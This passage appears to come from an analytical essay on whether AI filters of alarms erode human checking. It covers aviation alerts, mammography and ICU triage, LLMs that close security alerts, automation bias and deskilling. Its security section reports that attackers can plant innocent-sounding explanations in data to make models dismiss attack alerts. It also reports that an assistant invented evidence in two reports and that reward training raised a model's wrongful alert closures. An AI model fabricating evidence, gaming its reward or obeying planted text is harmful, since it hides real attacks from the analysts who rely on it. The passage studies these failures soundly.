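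The controller checked the alert by asking the crew whose view of the traffic was in doubt. They had told him two minutes earlier that they could see the jet, but they had probably been looking at something else, so their answer could repeat the same mistake. The investigators concluded that he should have warned both crews and told them how to turn or climb. They thought he asked a question instead because it took less mental effort. He was handling 12 aircraft, after a supervisor had left two control positions combined. Controllers had also come to expect pilots to avoid each other by eye, because pilots had done so successfully for years.

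A filter played a part here too. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first points out nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, orders the pilots to climb or descend. Designers block those orders close to the ground, where a sudden descent is dangerous. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the jet's system had worked as designed, but the altitude limits prevented the higher-level alerts. The aircraft met at about 278 feet. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, investigators believed a newer generation of the system, called ACAS X, could have greatly reduced the risk. The NTSB has recommended requiring it on new and existing aircraft.

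False alarms can do harm even when people handle them properly. In June 2026, an erroneous warning light slowed a takeoff in Boston, a controller forgot that he had cleared that plane to go, and two planes nearly collided (Cooper, 2026, *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm*).

### How aviation handles its alerts

Written rules require American controllers to put keeping aircraft apart and issuing safety alerts first, and to use their judgment about everything else. A rule like this means a busy controller doesn't have to decide each time whether an alert deserves attention, although it was not enough in Washington. The NTSB's Guam report describes newer equipment that lets controllers silence an alert by pressing a key but keeps the alert on the screen until the danger has passed. The equipment also records every decision to inhibit alerts.

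Pilots and controllers can also report incidents that ended harmlessly. *Modeling operator responses to alerts* (2009) used such reports about ground-proximity warnings to test a theory of how people respond to alerts. The theory did not fit the reports, so the researchers had to develop another. Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, so airlines also analyse recorded flight data. But the Flight Safety Foundation complained that these records left out the warning unit's model, software version and database version. Without those details, analysts could count nuisance alerts but could not tell which ones an update would have prevented.

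Aviation regulators also look for warnings that failed to sound. After the Guam crash, the FAA inspected 191 low-altitude warning systems and found software errors at three airports. Fixing the alerts at Guam took longer. In September 1999, an FAA representative told the NTSB that the tower there was now receiving audible alerts, but two weeks later an official of the company that ran the tower said it was not. The equipment was in place, but the alarm sounded only if the approach controllers electronically transferred responsibility for a plane to the tower, which they never did. The FAA changed the settings on 24 October 1999, more than two years after the crash.

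## What AI triage has done where it is in use

Unlike the Guam filter, AI filters learn from examples which alerts to pass. There may be no written rule to inspect, so people have to judge these filters by their errors. The fourth premise of the erosion argument is that filters will still pass some false alarms and will create some of their own. It omits that filters can also discard real events. People can count these errors more accurately when the truth comes out later. It usually does with breast cancer, so the best measurements come from that field.

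### Breast screening

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce that work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the AI group, one radiologist read every mammogram and a second also read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

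The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. It is the closest measure of missed cancers, although some interval cancers will have started growing after the screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial can't show that AI reduced interval cancers. It does show that the AI group was unlikely to be more than 20% worse, the limit the researchers had set. Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so triage didn't add false alarms.

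Screening with AI also found 80.5% of the known cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, but this difference overstates the benefit. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, yet interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the 76 extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save some women's lives and lead others to have treatment they don't need.

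A Spanish study of 31,301 women went further and let the software clear mammograms without any radiologist. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy passed low-risk mammograms as normal, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Screening found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but radiologists called back 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%. For each extra cancer found, they called back about seven more women, six of whom did not have cancer. Any cancers in the mammograms that the software cleared would appear later as interval cancers, so the detection rate excludes them and doesn't measure how many the strategy misses.

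*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which Google's AI system replaced the second human reader on 115,973 past British screenings. The research team included Google staff. One human reader and the AI together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two had found. Reading time fell by 32%. The exchange is good overall, but the 40 women who would lose by it are different from the 231 who would gain, and 35 of the 40 had high-risk cancers.

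The GEMINI study avoided this trade-off. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI's only role was to send cases they had cleared to a further panel. Used this way, AI can raise false alarms and add to radiologists' work, but it can't cause them to miss a cancer.

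Other hospitals use AI to change the order of the queue. Every case stays on the list, so radiologists still read the ones the software fails to flag, but later. Suppose 40 scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and the software moves eight of them, spread evenly through the list, to the front. On average, radiologists reach each flagged scan 80 minutes sooner and each of the other 32 scans 20 minutes later. If the software misses one urgent scan in ten, that patient waits longer than they would have without it.

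Evidence on that delay is scarce. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes using a free AI model, Mirai, to speed up the evaluation of high-risk patients. It discusses benefits only for the patients who were moved up. A full evaluation would also measure the wait for patients with cancer whom the model did not flag.

### Alarms in intensive care

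AI triage of intensive-care alarms has a long research history, but the results still come mainly from stored recordings. In 2015 the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge invited researchers to separate true heart-rhythm alarms from false ones. The data came from four hospitals, and experts had labelled each alarm, according to *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction*. The organisers scored each entry as

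$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + 5\,FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of true alarms kept, *TN* false alarms suppressed, *FP* false alarms kept and *FN* true alarms suppressed. A silenced true alarm therefore weighed five times as much in the denominator as a false alarm that still sounded. That was a heavy penalty for a contest but a light one for a hospital, since few doctors would accept a missed cardiac arrest to save five wasted trips to the bedside.

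The winners suppressed 88% of false alarms but also 8% of true ones, according to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*. With 30 more seconds of data, which is a long delay if the heart has stopped, they suppressed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones. By the earlier formula, *d′* rose from about 2.6 to 3.2, so the extra data improved discrimination rather than just moving the threshold.

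Recent work concentrates on ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes a system that can keep an alarm, suppress it or defer the decision. On a benchmark where 71% of alarms are false, it suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones. At those rates, it would remove about 531 false alarms and four genuine ones out of every 1,000 alarms, leaving about 180 false alarms for staff or further checks.

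Syed and Yasaei also wanted to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of suppressed alarms would be genuine. They could give this guarantee in all three runs on the standard data split. In a stricter test, they could give it in only one of 15 runs when they tried 885 combinations of settings, and in eight of 15 when they first narrowed the choice on separate data. Trying more combinations made it more likely that one would look safe by chance, so each needed stronger evidence. The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, although several can come from the same recording.

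*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) reports a higher Challenge score on the same benchmark, 85.08 compared with 83.33. But the score combines both kinds of error, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many genuine alarms the system would silence.

### Language models that close security alerts

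In a security operations centre, a language model typically receives an alert with related log entries and facts such as who owns the device. Some designs let it search for more. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and the evidence it relied on. If the verdict is "benign" and the confidence is high enough, the surrounding program closes the alert. Otherwise, it goes to an analyst.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. In one two-day run, the detectors found 39 attacks and raised 32.7 false alerts a day.

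| Who could close alerts | False alerts a day reaching analysts | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| A small Gemini model | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| The same model, only at high confidence and lower risk | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

The analysts' queue looked much better in every case, but with Gemini 4 it was missing almost a third of the attacks that the detectors had found.

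Canale used a more careful design and did better. It combined evidence across accounts and devices before the model saw it, and sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Over three simulated runs, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. False alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The model's judgment only partly explains these results. It closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but the attacks stayed visible because each had set off another alert that got through. In three new runs, the model lost four attacks. Attackers can also put innocent-sounding explanations in the data a model reads, and the models closed more attack alerts when such explanations were present.

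Tsegai and colleagues examined what the models had done before each decision to see why five common designs each missed at least 40% of attack alerts. When no search returned any records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. The models treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless, without checking whether they had searched in the right place. They had no good reason to trust an empty result, unlike the officers of November 1979, who knew that their satellites were working.

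Telling a model to check its own work made results worse. In one design, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones. The team's redesigned system had a separate agent challenge the first without seeing its private reasoning, and required stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Its miss rate was much lower, but it sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with at most 14% for the common designs. The main tests used GPT-4.1, now an old model, but a small open model did almost as well in the new design, so the way people organise the investigation evidently matters a great deal.

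*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In one test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified every true attack and cleared 46 of 50 false alerts. However, Tsegai and colleagues point out that this benchmark gives the model a selected recording of network traffic. In their own test, the model had to work out what to look for, which is closer to an analyst's job.

An average miss rate can also hide where the misses fall, as the Guam filter showed. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested AI agents on warnings about flaws in software code. The best agent wrongly dismissed 22% of 1,411 real flaws, but it missed fewer than 3% for several classic kinds in which an attacker slips commands into a program's input. Most of its misses were flaws that are harder to find by tracing data through the code, and a team relying on the average would not know to look for them.

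### What happened in a working security centre

Field results are rarer than benchmark results. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, put an AI assistant into a university's security centre. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted reports, but analysts made every decision, so it removed no alerts. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 cases they chose. The three who used it most saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, although the comparison relies on their own estimates of how long cases had taken before.

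The assistant classified 38 cases as benign, 40 as uncertain and 30 as malicious. Analysts closed 26 of the uncertain cases as benign. Fifteen of those involved a kind of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew from experience how common these tunnels were, and the assistant had no tool for finding that out. This supports the second premise, that people's doubt rests partly on experience.

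The assistant also created false evidence. One report treated malware as if it were on the user's computer, when the alert had mentioned it only as background. In another, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, which the analyst caught by asking where it had come from. So the fourth premise is right that AI triage can produce its own false alarms, though these were only two of 108 cases.

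For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security centres at 17 organisations. One manager described a language model that kept flagging scheduled nightly backups as possible data theft. But the interviewees worried most about over-reliance and the missed attacks it could cause. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one security chief told them. Many wanted models to lean towards false alarms rather than misses. These are opinions, and the study did not measure how many attacks anyone missed.

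### Misses that nobody counts

Security centres would struggle to count the intrusions their software misses, because an intruder may never be discovered once the software has closed the alert. The MASAI researchers could count missed cancers because women eventually received a diagnosis, though completing two years of follow-up for everyone took until December 2025.

Suppose a filter misses a share *m* of real alerts. Analysts then see

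$$\text{real alerts seen} = \text{real alerts received} \times (1 - m)$$

and they know only the number on the left. If they find nine real attacks in a month, the filter may have received ten and lost one, or received 18 and lost half. If the filter gets worse, they find fewer attacks, which looks just like a quieter month.

The share of closed alerts that were truly benign is no better a guide. In the earlier example with 10 real alerts among 10,000, a filter that closed every alert would be right 99.9% of the time. The example's own filter closes about 9,980 alerts, one of them real, so someone reviewing 500 closed alerts at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

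Misses can stay hidden even when a person signs off on every case. In Banstola and colleagues' figures, analysts closed as benign all 38 cases that the assistant had called benign. The assistant may have been right every time, but nobody independently checked those decisions, so the results would not show an error made by both the assistant and the analyst. When analysts changed a verdict, they made it less alarming in 34 cases and more alarming in two.

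### New patients, machines and attackers

A filter that works well at first can get worse even if its software doesn't change. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently at 12 London screening sites, with its threshold based on mammograms from 2016. On the 2023 mammograms, it would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. A standard measure of how well it distinguished women with cancer from healthy women had not changed, but the same threshold flagged more healthy women in the new population. In the older data, the system would have called back 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer machine and 6.3% of those from an older machine by the same manufacturer.

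The researchers noticed the excess recalls within about two weeks, because they could count recalls immediately, and adjusted the threshold. A rise in missed cancers would have been much harder to spot, since screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the whole deployment.

Canale found the same pattern in software that detects malicious programs. He set a threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but in two later months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%, although the software's ability to tell malicious files from harmless ones had hardly changed. Another detector flagged 0.09% of harmless programs made with familiar development tools but 29.9% of those made with tools absent from its training. Growth alone can also reduce detection. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one system found within a limit of ten false alerts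 a day fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack had to stand out from ten times as much harmless activity.

Unlike patients and machines, attackers change on purpose. Canale trained a small model on some types of attack, and it wrongly closed 11% of alerts from those types and 36% of alerts from new ones. Further training with rewards raised the error rate on new types to between 43% and 86% in six runs.

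The reward scheme may explain this. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing a real one. Sending an alert for review earned nothing if it was false and half a point if it was real. If *p* is the probability of an attack, closing the alert has an expected reward of 1 − 2*p*, and review has one of 0.5*p*. Closing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, even at 39%, when few security managers would close the alert. Canale treats the explanation as a hypothesis, and a five-fold penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

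### What these results can say about very rare events

Breast cancer is common enough, at several cases per 1,000 screenings, for testers to measure how often a filter misses it. For much rarer events, even a perfect test record proves little. If a filter loses none of *n* real events, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Gemini 4 lost none of 25 simulated attacks, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 12%, so the later losses were not surprising. To show that a filter misses fewer than one real event in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 real events without a miss, and missile-warning centres have never had a real event.

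Simulations can supply the numbers, but they contain only the attacks their designers imagined. Canale's full system detected 88% of attacks of the types he had used to tune its rules, and 17% of attacks of the types he had held back. Most of that drop came from the detection rules, which run before the language model.

The percentage of false alarms a filter removes is also a poor measure of how it handles rare ones. A filter that removes 90% of false alarms can handle the common ones, such as those caused by loose sensors and routine logins. It could still let through every false alarm that looked like a mass missile attack, because these are too rare to change the percentage much.

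## Whether people still check when a machine has checked first

The third premise of the erosion argument is that triage reduces both people's experience of false alarms and the independent evidence available to them. Triage clearly reduces that experience, but the independent evidence can stay on the screen while people stop looking at it.

Psychologists call this problem automation bias and distinguish two kinds of error. In the usual definitions, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses, people make an error of commission when they follow a system's incorrect advice and an error of omission when they miss a problem it did not flag. The opposite problem is disuse, in which people neglect a sound system, often because its false alarms have put them off.

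### A simulated flight with a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over the eight flights, they had to respond to 100 events on the gauges or map by pressing a button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

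Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or map would have exposed each one. Only one student followed none of them.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% on average when it was right 94% of the time. They still followed its instructions, and their doubt seldom led them to check. But the students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did follow fewer of them.

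The aid still improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped them with the 88 events it handled properly. Based on these averages, and assuming the students behaved the same way, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it got about one event in five wrong. That calculation treats all events as equally important, so it would be a poor guide for a missile-warning centre, where one mistake could outweigh thousands of correct responses.

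Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. In the experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the displays and did multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students who worked alone.

Professional pilots made the same mistake in a simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Before the flight, researchers reminded them that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire. When a false fire message appeared, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message was not enough evidence of a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

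The American officers of November 1979 did compare the computer's attack display with the sensors, within about a minute. Their only task was to judge whether the attack was real, whereas the students had a moving target to follow and the pilots had a plane to fly. The officers also had the sensors' reports in front of them. Triage can therefore make independent evidence less effective as a check, even when it remains available, if people have other work and must look for the evidence.

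### Doctors shown a wrong answer

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. No real AI was involved, so better models since then have not made this finding obsolete. But the researchers didn't compare these results with ratings made without suggestions, so some of the difference could be because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which can't establish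 how large or lasting the harm is.

Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's blood vessels. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, so the study cannot show that experts are immune to automation bias, and the experts in Dratsch's study were susceptible to it.

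Some doctors judge a case correctly and still follow an AI that is wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists first put breast images into standard risk categories and then chose what to do for the patient. In cases they had categorised correctly but the AI had got wrong, they followed the AI in choosing treatment or tests 19.4% of the time. The pilots who shut down their engines also acted against their own stated judgment. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University London, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that agreeing with an AI can look less risky, because an expert who wrongly overrules it has to defend that decision.

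These experiments measure different things. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict method that counts only the cases in which people first judge correctly and then change their minds because of a wrong output. By a similar measure, Berger and colleagues found much less deference than Dratsch's results might suggest. But Berger's participants had already formed a judgment before they saw the advice, whereas someone working through a filtered queue sees the software's classification first.

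The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In a randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people working with an AI's suggested labels were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The effect of effort fits the chemical-plant experiments, in which people kept checking alarms when a check was quick and they had time.

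### People who trust the machine too little

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) found that military cadets were less likely than the public to switch to a wrong answer after advice from an AI, although soldiers might be expected to be more prone to automation bias because they often have to decide quickly. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and the public 9.0%. Counting only trials where the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were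 8.3% and 18.2%.

The cadets also responded more to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' results, which is plausible but unproven. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with the public's 52%, although the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. The experiment tested only errors of commission, while a filter that closes alerts mainly raises the risk of errors of omission.

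Kahn and colleagues report that undue distrust was far more common than undue trust, because both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably much too high. The numbers of trials suggest that the researchers included every easier trial with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. Participants whose first answer already matched the correct advice would apparently count as having rejected it, simply because they didn't change their answer. Berger and colleagues provide better evidence of undue distrust, since their participants mostly rejected correct advice that contradicted them.

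Deference to a machine can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to follow a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back toward their earlier practice. This only partly counters the erosion argument, because people who follow a machine's advice less have not necessarily started to check it.

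### Practice and its loss

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation deprives operators of the practice they need to supervise it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through use and feedback. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be out of practice just when an unusual fault demands more skill than normal work does.

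Watching does not keep the operator alert either. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

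She also thought that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in thinking about the plant. That supports the second premise of the erosion argument, though the hospital studies suggest that people learn only from alarms they investigate. She described a study by Ephrath in which checking the computer made the system perform worse. Operators with a computer aid still made every decision themselves, so the checking added to their work.

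Some of the few direct measurements of lost skill in medicine come from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge doctors by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for this search in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Nineteen experienced doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived. In the months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

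The AI may not have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, which would also happen if their earlier rates had been high by chance.

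The results with the AI switched on strengthen these doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also below their earlier rate without AI. If the AI had only weakened their unaided skill, they should not have done worse than before while using it. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for cancer, hardly changed.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that three months seemed a very short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They might instead have changed their habits. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors were reallocating their skills. A doctor who expects the AI to spot growths may put less effort into looking for them and more into exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study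 was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

A larger trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

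| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Chance could explain the before-and-after differences in both groups of the Norwegian trial. The results also make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 of their earlier level. In Norway, the confidence intervals for the corresponding odds ratios were 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors and 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced ones. However, the two studies counted different growths, and some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline, but it ran for three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

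Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. It would then be a change in attention, which fits an earlier finding that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is helping them. That would be reassuring for a hospital whose AI breaks down for a month, but less so for a security centre, where the filter runs every day and analysts would always be in the position of the Polish doctors.

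Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of supervisors. Those of her day had been manual operators and still relied on skills that their successors would have no chance to acquire. The experienced doctors in both studies had also learned to find growths without AI, so neither study can show what happens to doctors who have always had it.

### Searching for something rare

Filters also change how often people find what they are looking for. People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, such as weapons in luggage, than when they are common. This prevalence effect occurs largely because people who hardly ever find a target need more evidence before they report one.

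Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested how radiologists' decisions change when cancers are common. They took 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women who had received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Radiologists read all of them without knowing the proportion of cancers, then read them again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI's verdicts displayed. The table compares their decisions with those of the radiologists who had read the same mammograms during ordinary screening, where cancers were rare. The last column gives discrimination, calculated with the earlier formula.

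| Reading | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women cleared | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
| Half cancers, no AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Half cancers, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how many cancers there were and unintentionally lowered their threshold for flagging cancer. The radiologists caught more cancers but raised far more false alarms. They were also worse at telling cancer from non-cancer than in ordinary screening, probably because they had no earlier images or patient histories to consult. Seeing the AI's verdicts made them better at this and moved their threshold back up towards the one the researchers had set for the AI.

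The filter in the earlier example leaves a queue in which 47% of alerts are real, much like this list. The prevalence effect predicts that analysts will catch more of the real alerts in such a queue than in the raw stream, but will also believe a larger share of the false ones. Up to a point, this is a sensible response to better odds. It becomes dangerous when an analyst judges an unusual false alarm by the threshold that suits ordinary alerts. The MASAI trial did not find that triage raised false alarms, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, including the low-risk ones.

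The prediction is the opposite for alerts that the filter discards. Almost all of these are false, so anyone who reviews a sample may eventually need very strong evidence to recognise a real one. Rare kinds of events within the queue could become similarly hard to recognise. An analyst who finds stolen passwords every day may take longer to recognise an attack she has never seen than another stolen password.

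*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a different task, leave out hazards they would otherwise report. According to its discussion, automation bias then makes a doctor unlikely to find the missing hazard independently.

### When both checkers make the same mistake

The value of a second check depends on whether the two checkers make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose software passes 1% of false alarms, and a person judging alone would believe 10% of them. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.1% of false alarms. More generally, the chance that both are wrong is

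$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where *p₁* and *p₂* are their error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the covariance, the extra overlap that arises because the same cases tend to mislead both. With *r* = 0.1, the formula gives 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.030, so the joint error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

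Even a correlation of 0.1 means that the person believes 40% of the false alarms the software passes, instead of 10%. At about 0.3, the highest correlation possible with these error rates, the person believes all of them. The pair is then wrong on 1% of false alarms, the same as the software alone.

Some correlation between an analyst's errors and the machine's is unavoidable, because certain cases are hard for everyone and both may use the same faulty data. Seeing the machine's verdict first increases that correlation. A correct verdict fixes mistakes the analyst would have made, while a wrong one leads the analyst into mistakes they might have avoided, so the analyst's remaining errors cluster on cases the machine also gets wrong. The analyst's overall error rate can fall at the same time, so a manager who looks only at accuracy might conclude that the analysts had become better checkers.

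Skitka's students followed this pattern, doing better overall with the aid but far worse on the events it missed. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, the radiologists found 16 cancers with the AI that they had missed without it, and missed 39 that they had found without it. Reading individually, they changed a verdict from suspicious to clear 168 times after seeing the AI's output, and from clear to suspicious only six times. Most of the changes to clear were correct, and together the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women. But they became less likely to catch cancers the AI missed. Correlated errors may also explain why separate judgments by a person and an AI beat AI advice in all ten of Berger and colleagues' datasets.

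A second AI may not be an independent checker. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether a language model relies too heavily on the assurances of a program it uses to scan software for flaws.

The formula applies to false alarms in a filtered queue because someone acts on one only if both the software and the person accept it. Real alerts are different because the system misses one if either the software or the person rejects it.

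### The Patriot and the Vincennes

People failed in two military disasters, one in which the machine was wrong and one in which it was right. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had wrongly classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

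A British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other air traffic. The crew therefore lacked both of the things that, according to the erosion argument, people need in order to doubt an alarm. In early April, another Patriot battery killed a US Navy pilot after the system misidentified his fighter as a ballistic missile.

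On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of harmful distrust of an algorithm. They write that the ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The crew seems instead to have misread the output. Aegis had recorded the plane climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an attack.

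More suspicion of the computer might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner. The Vincennes's computer had the correct altitude, and the crew were mistaken about it. They needed to check what they believed against the display, just as the officers in 1979 had checked a display against their sensors.

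## Whether an AI filter would have stopped or strengthened these alarms

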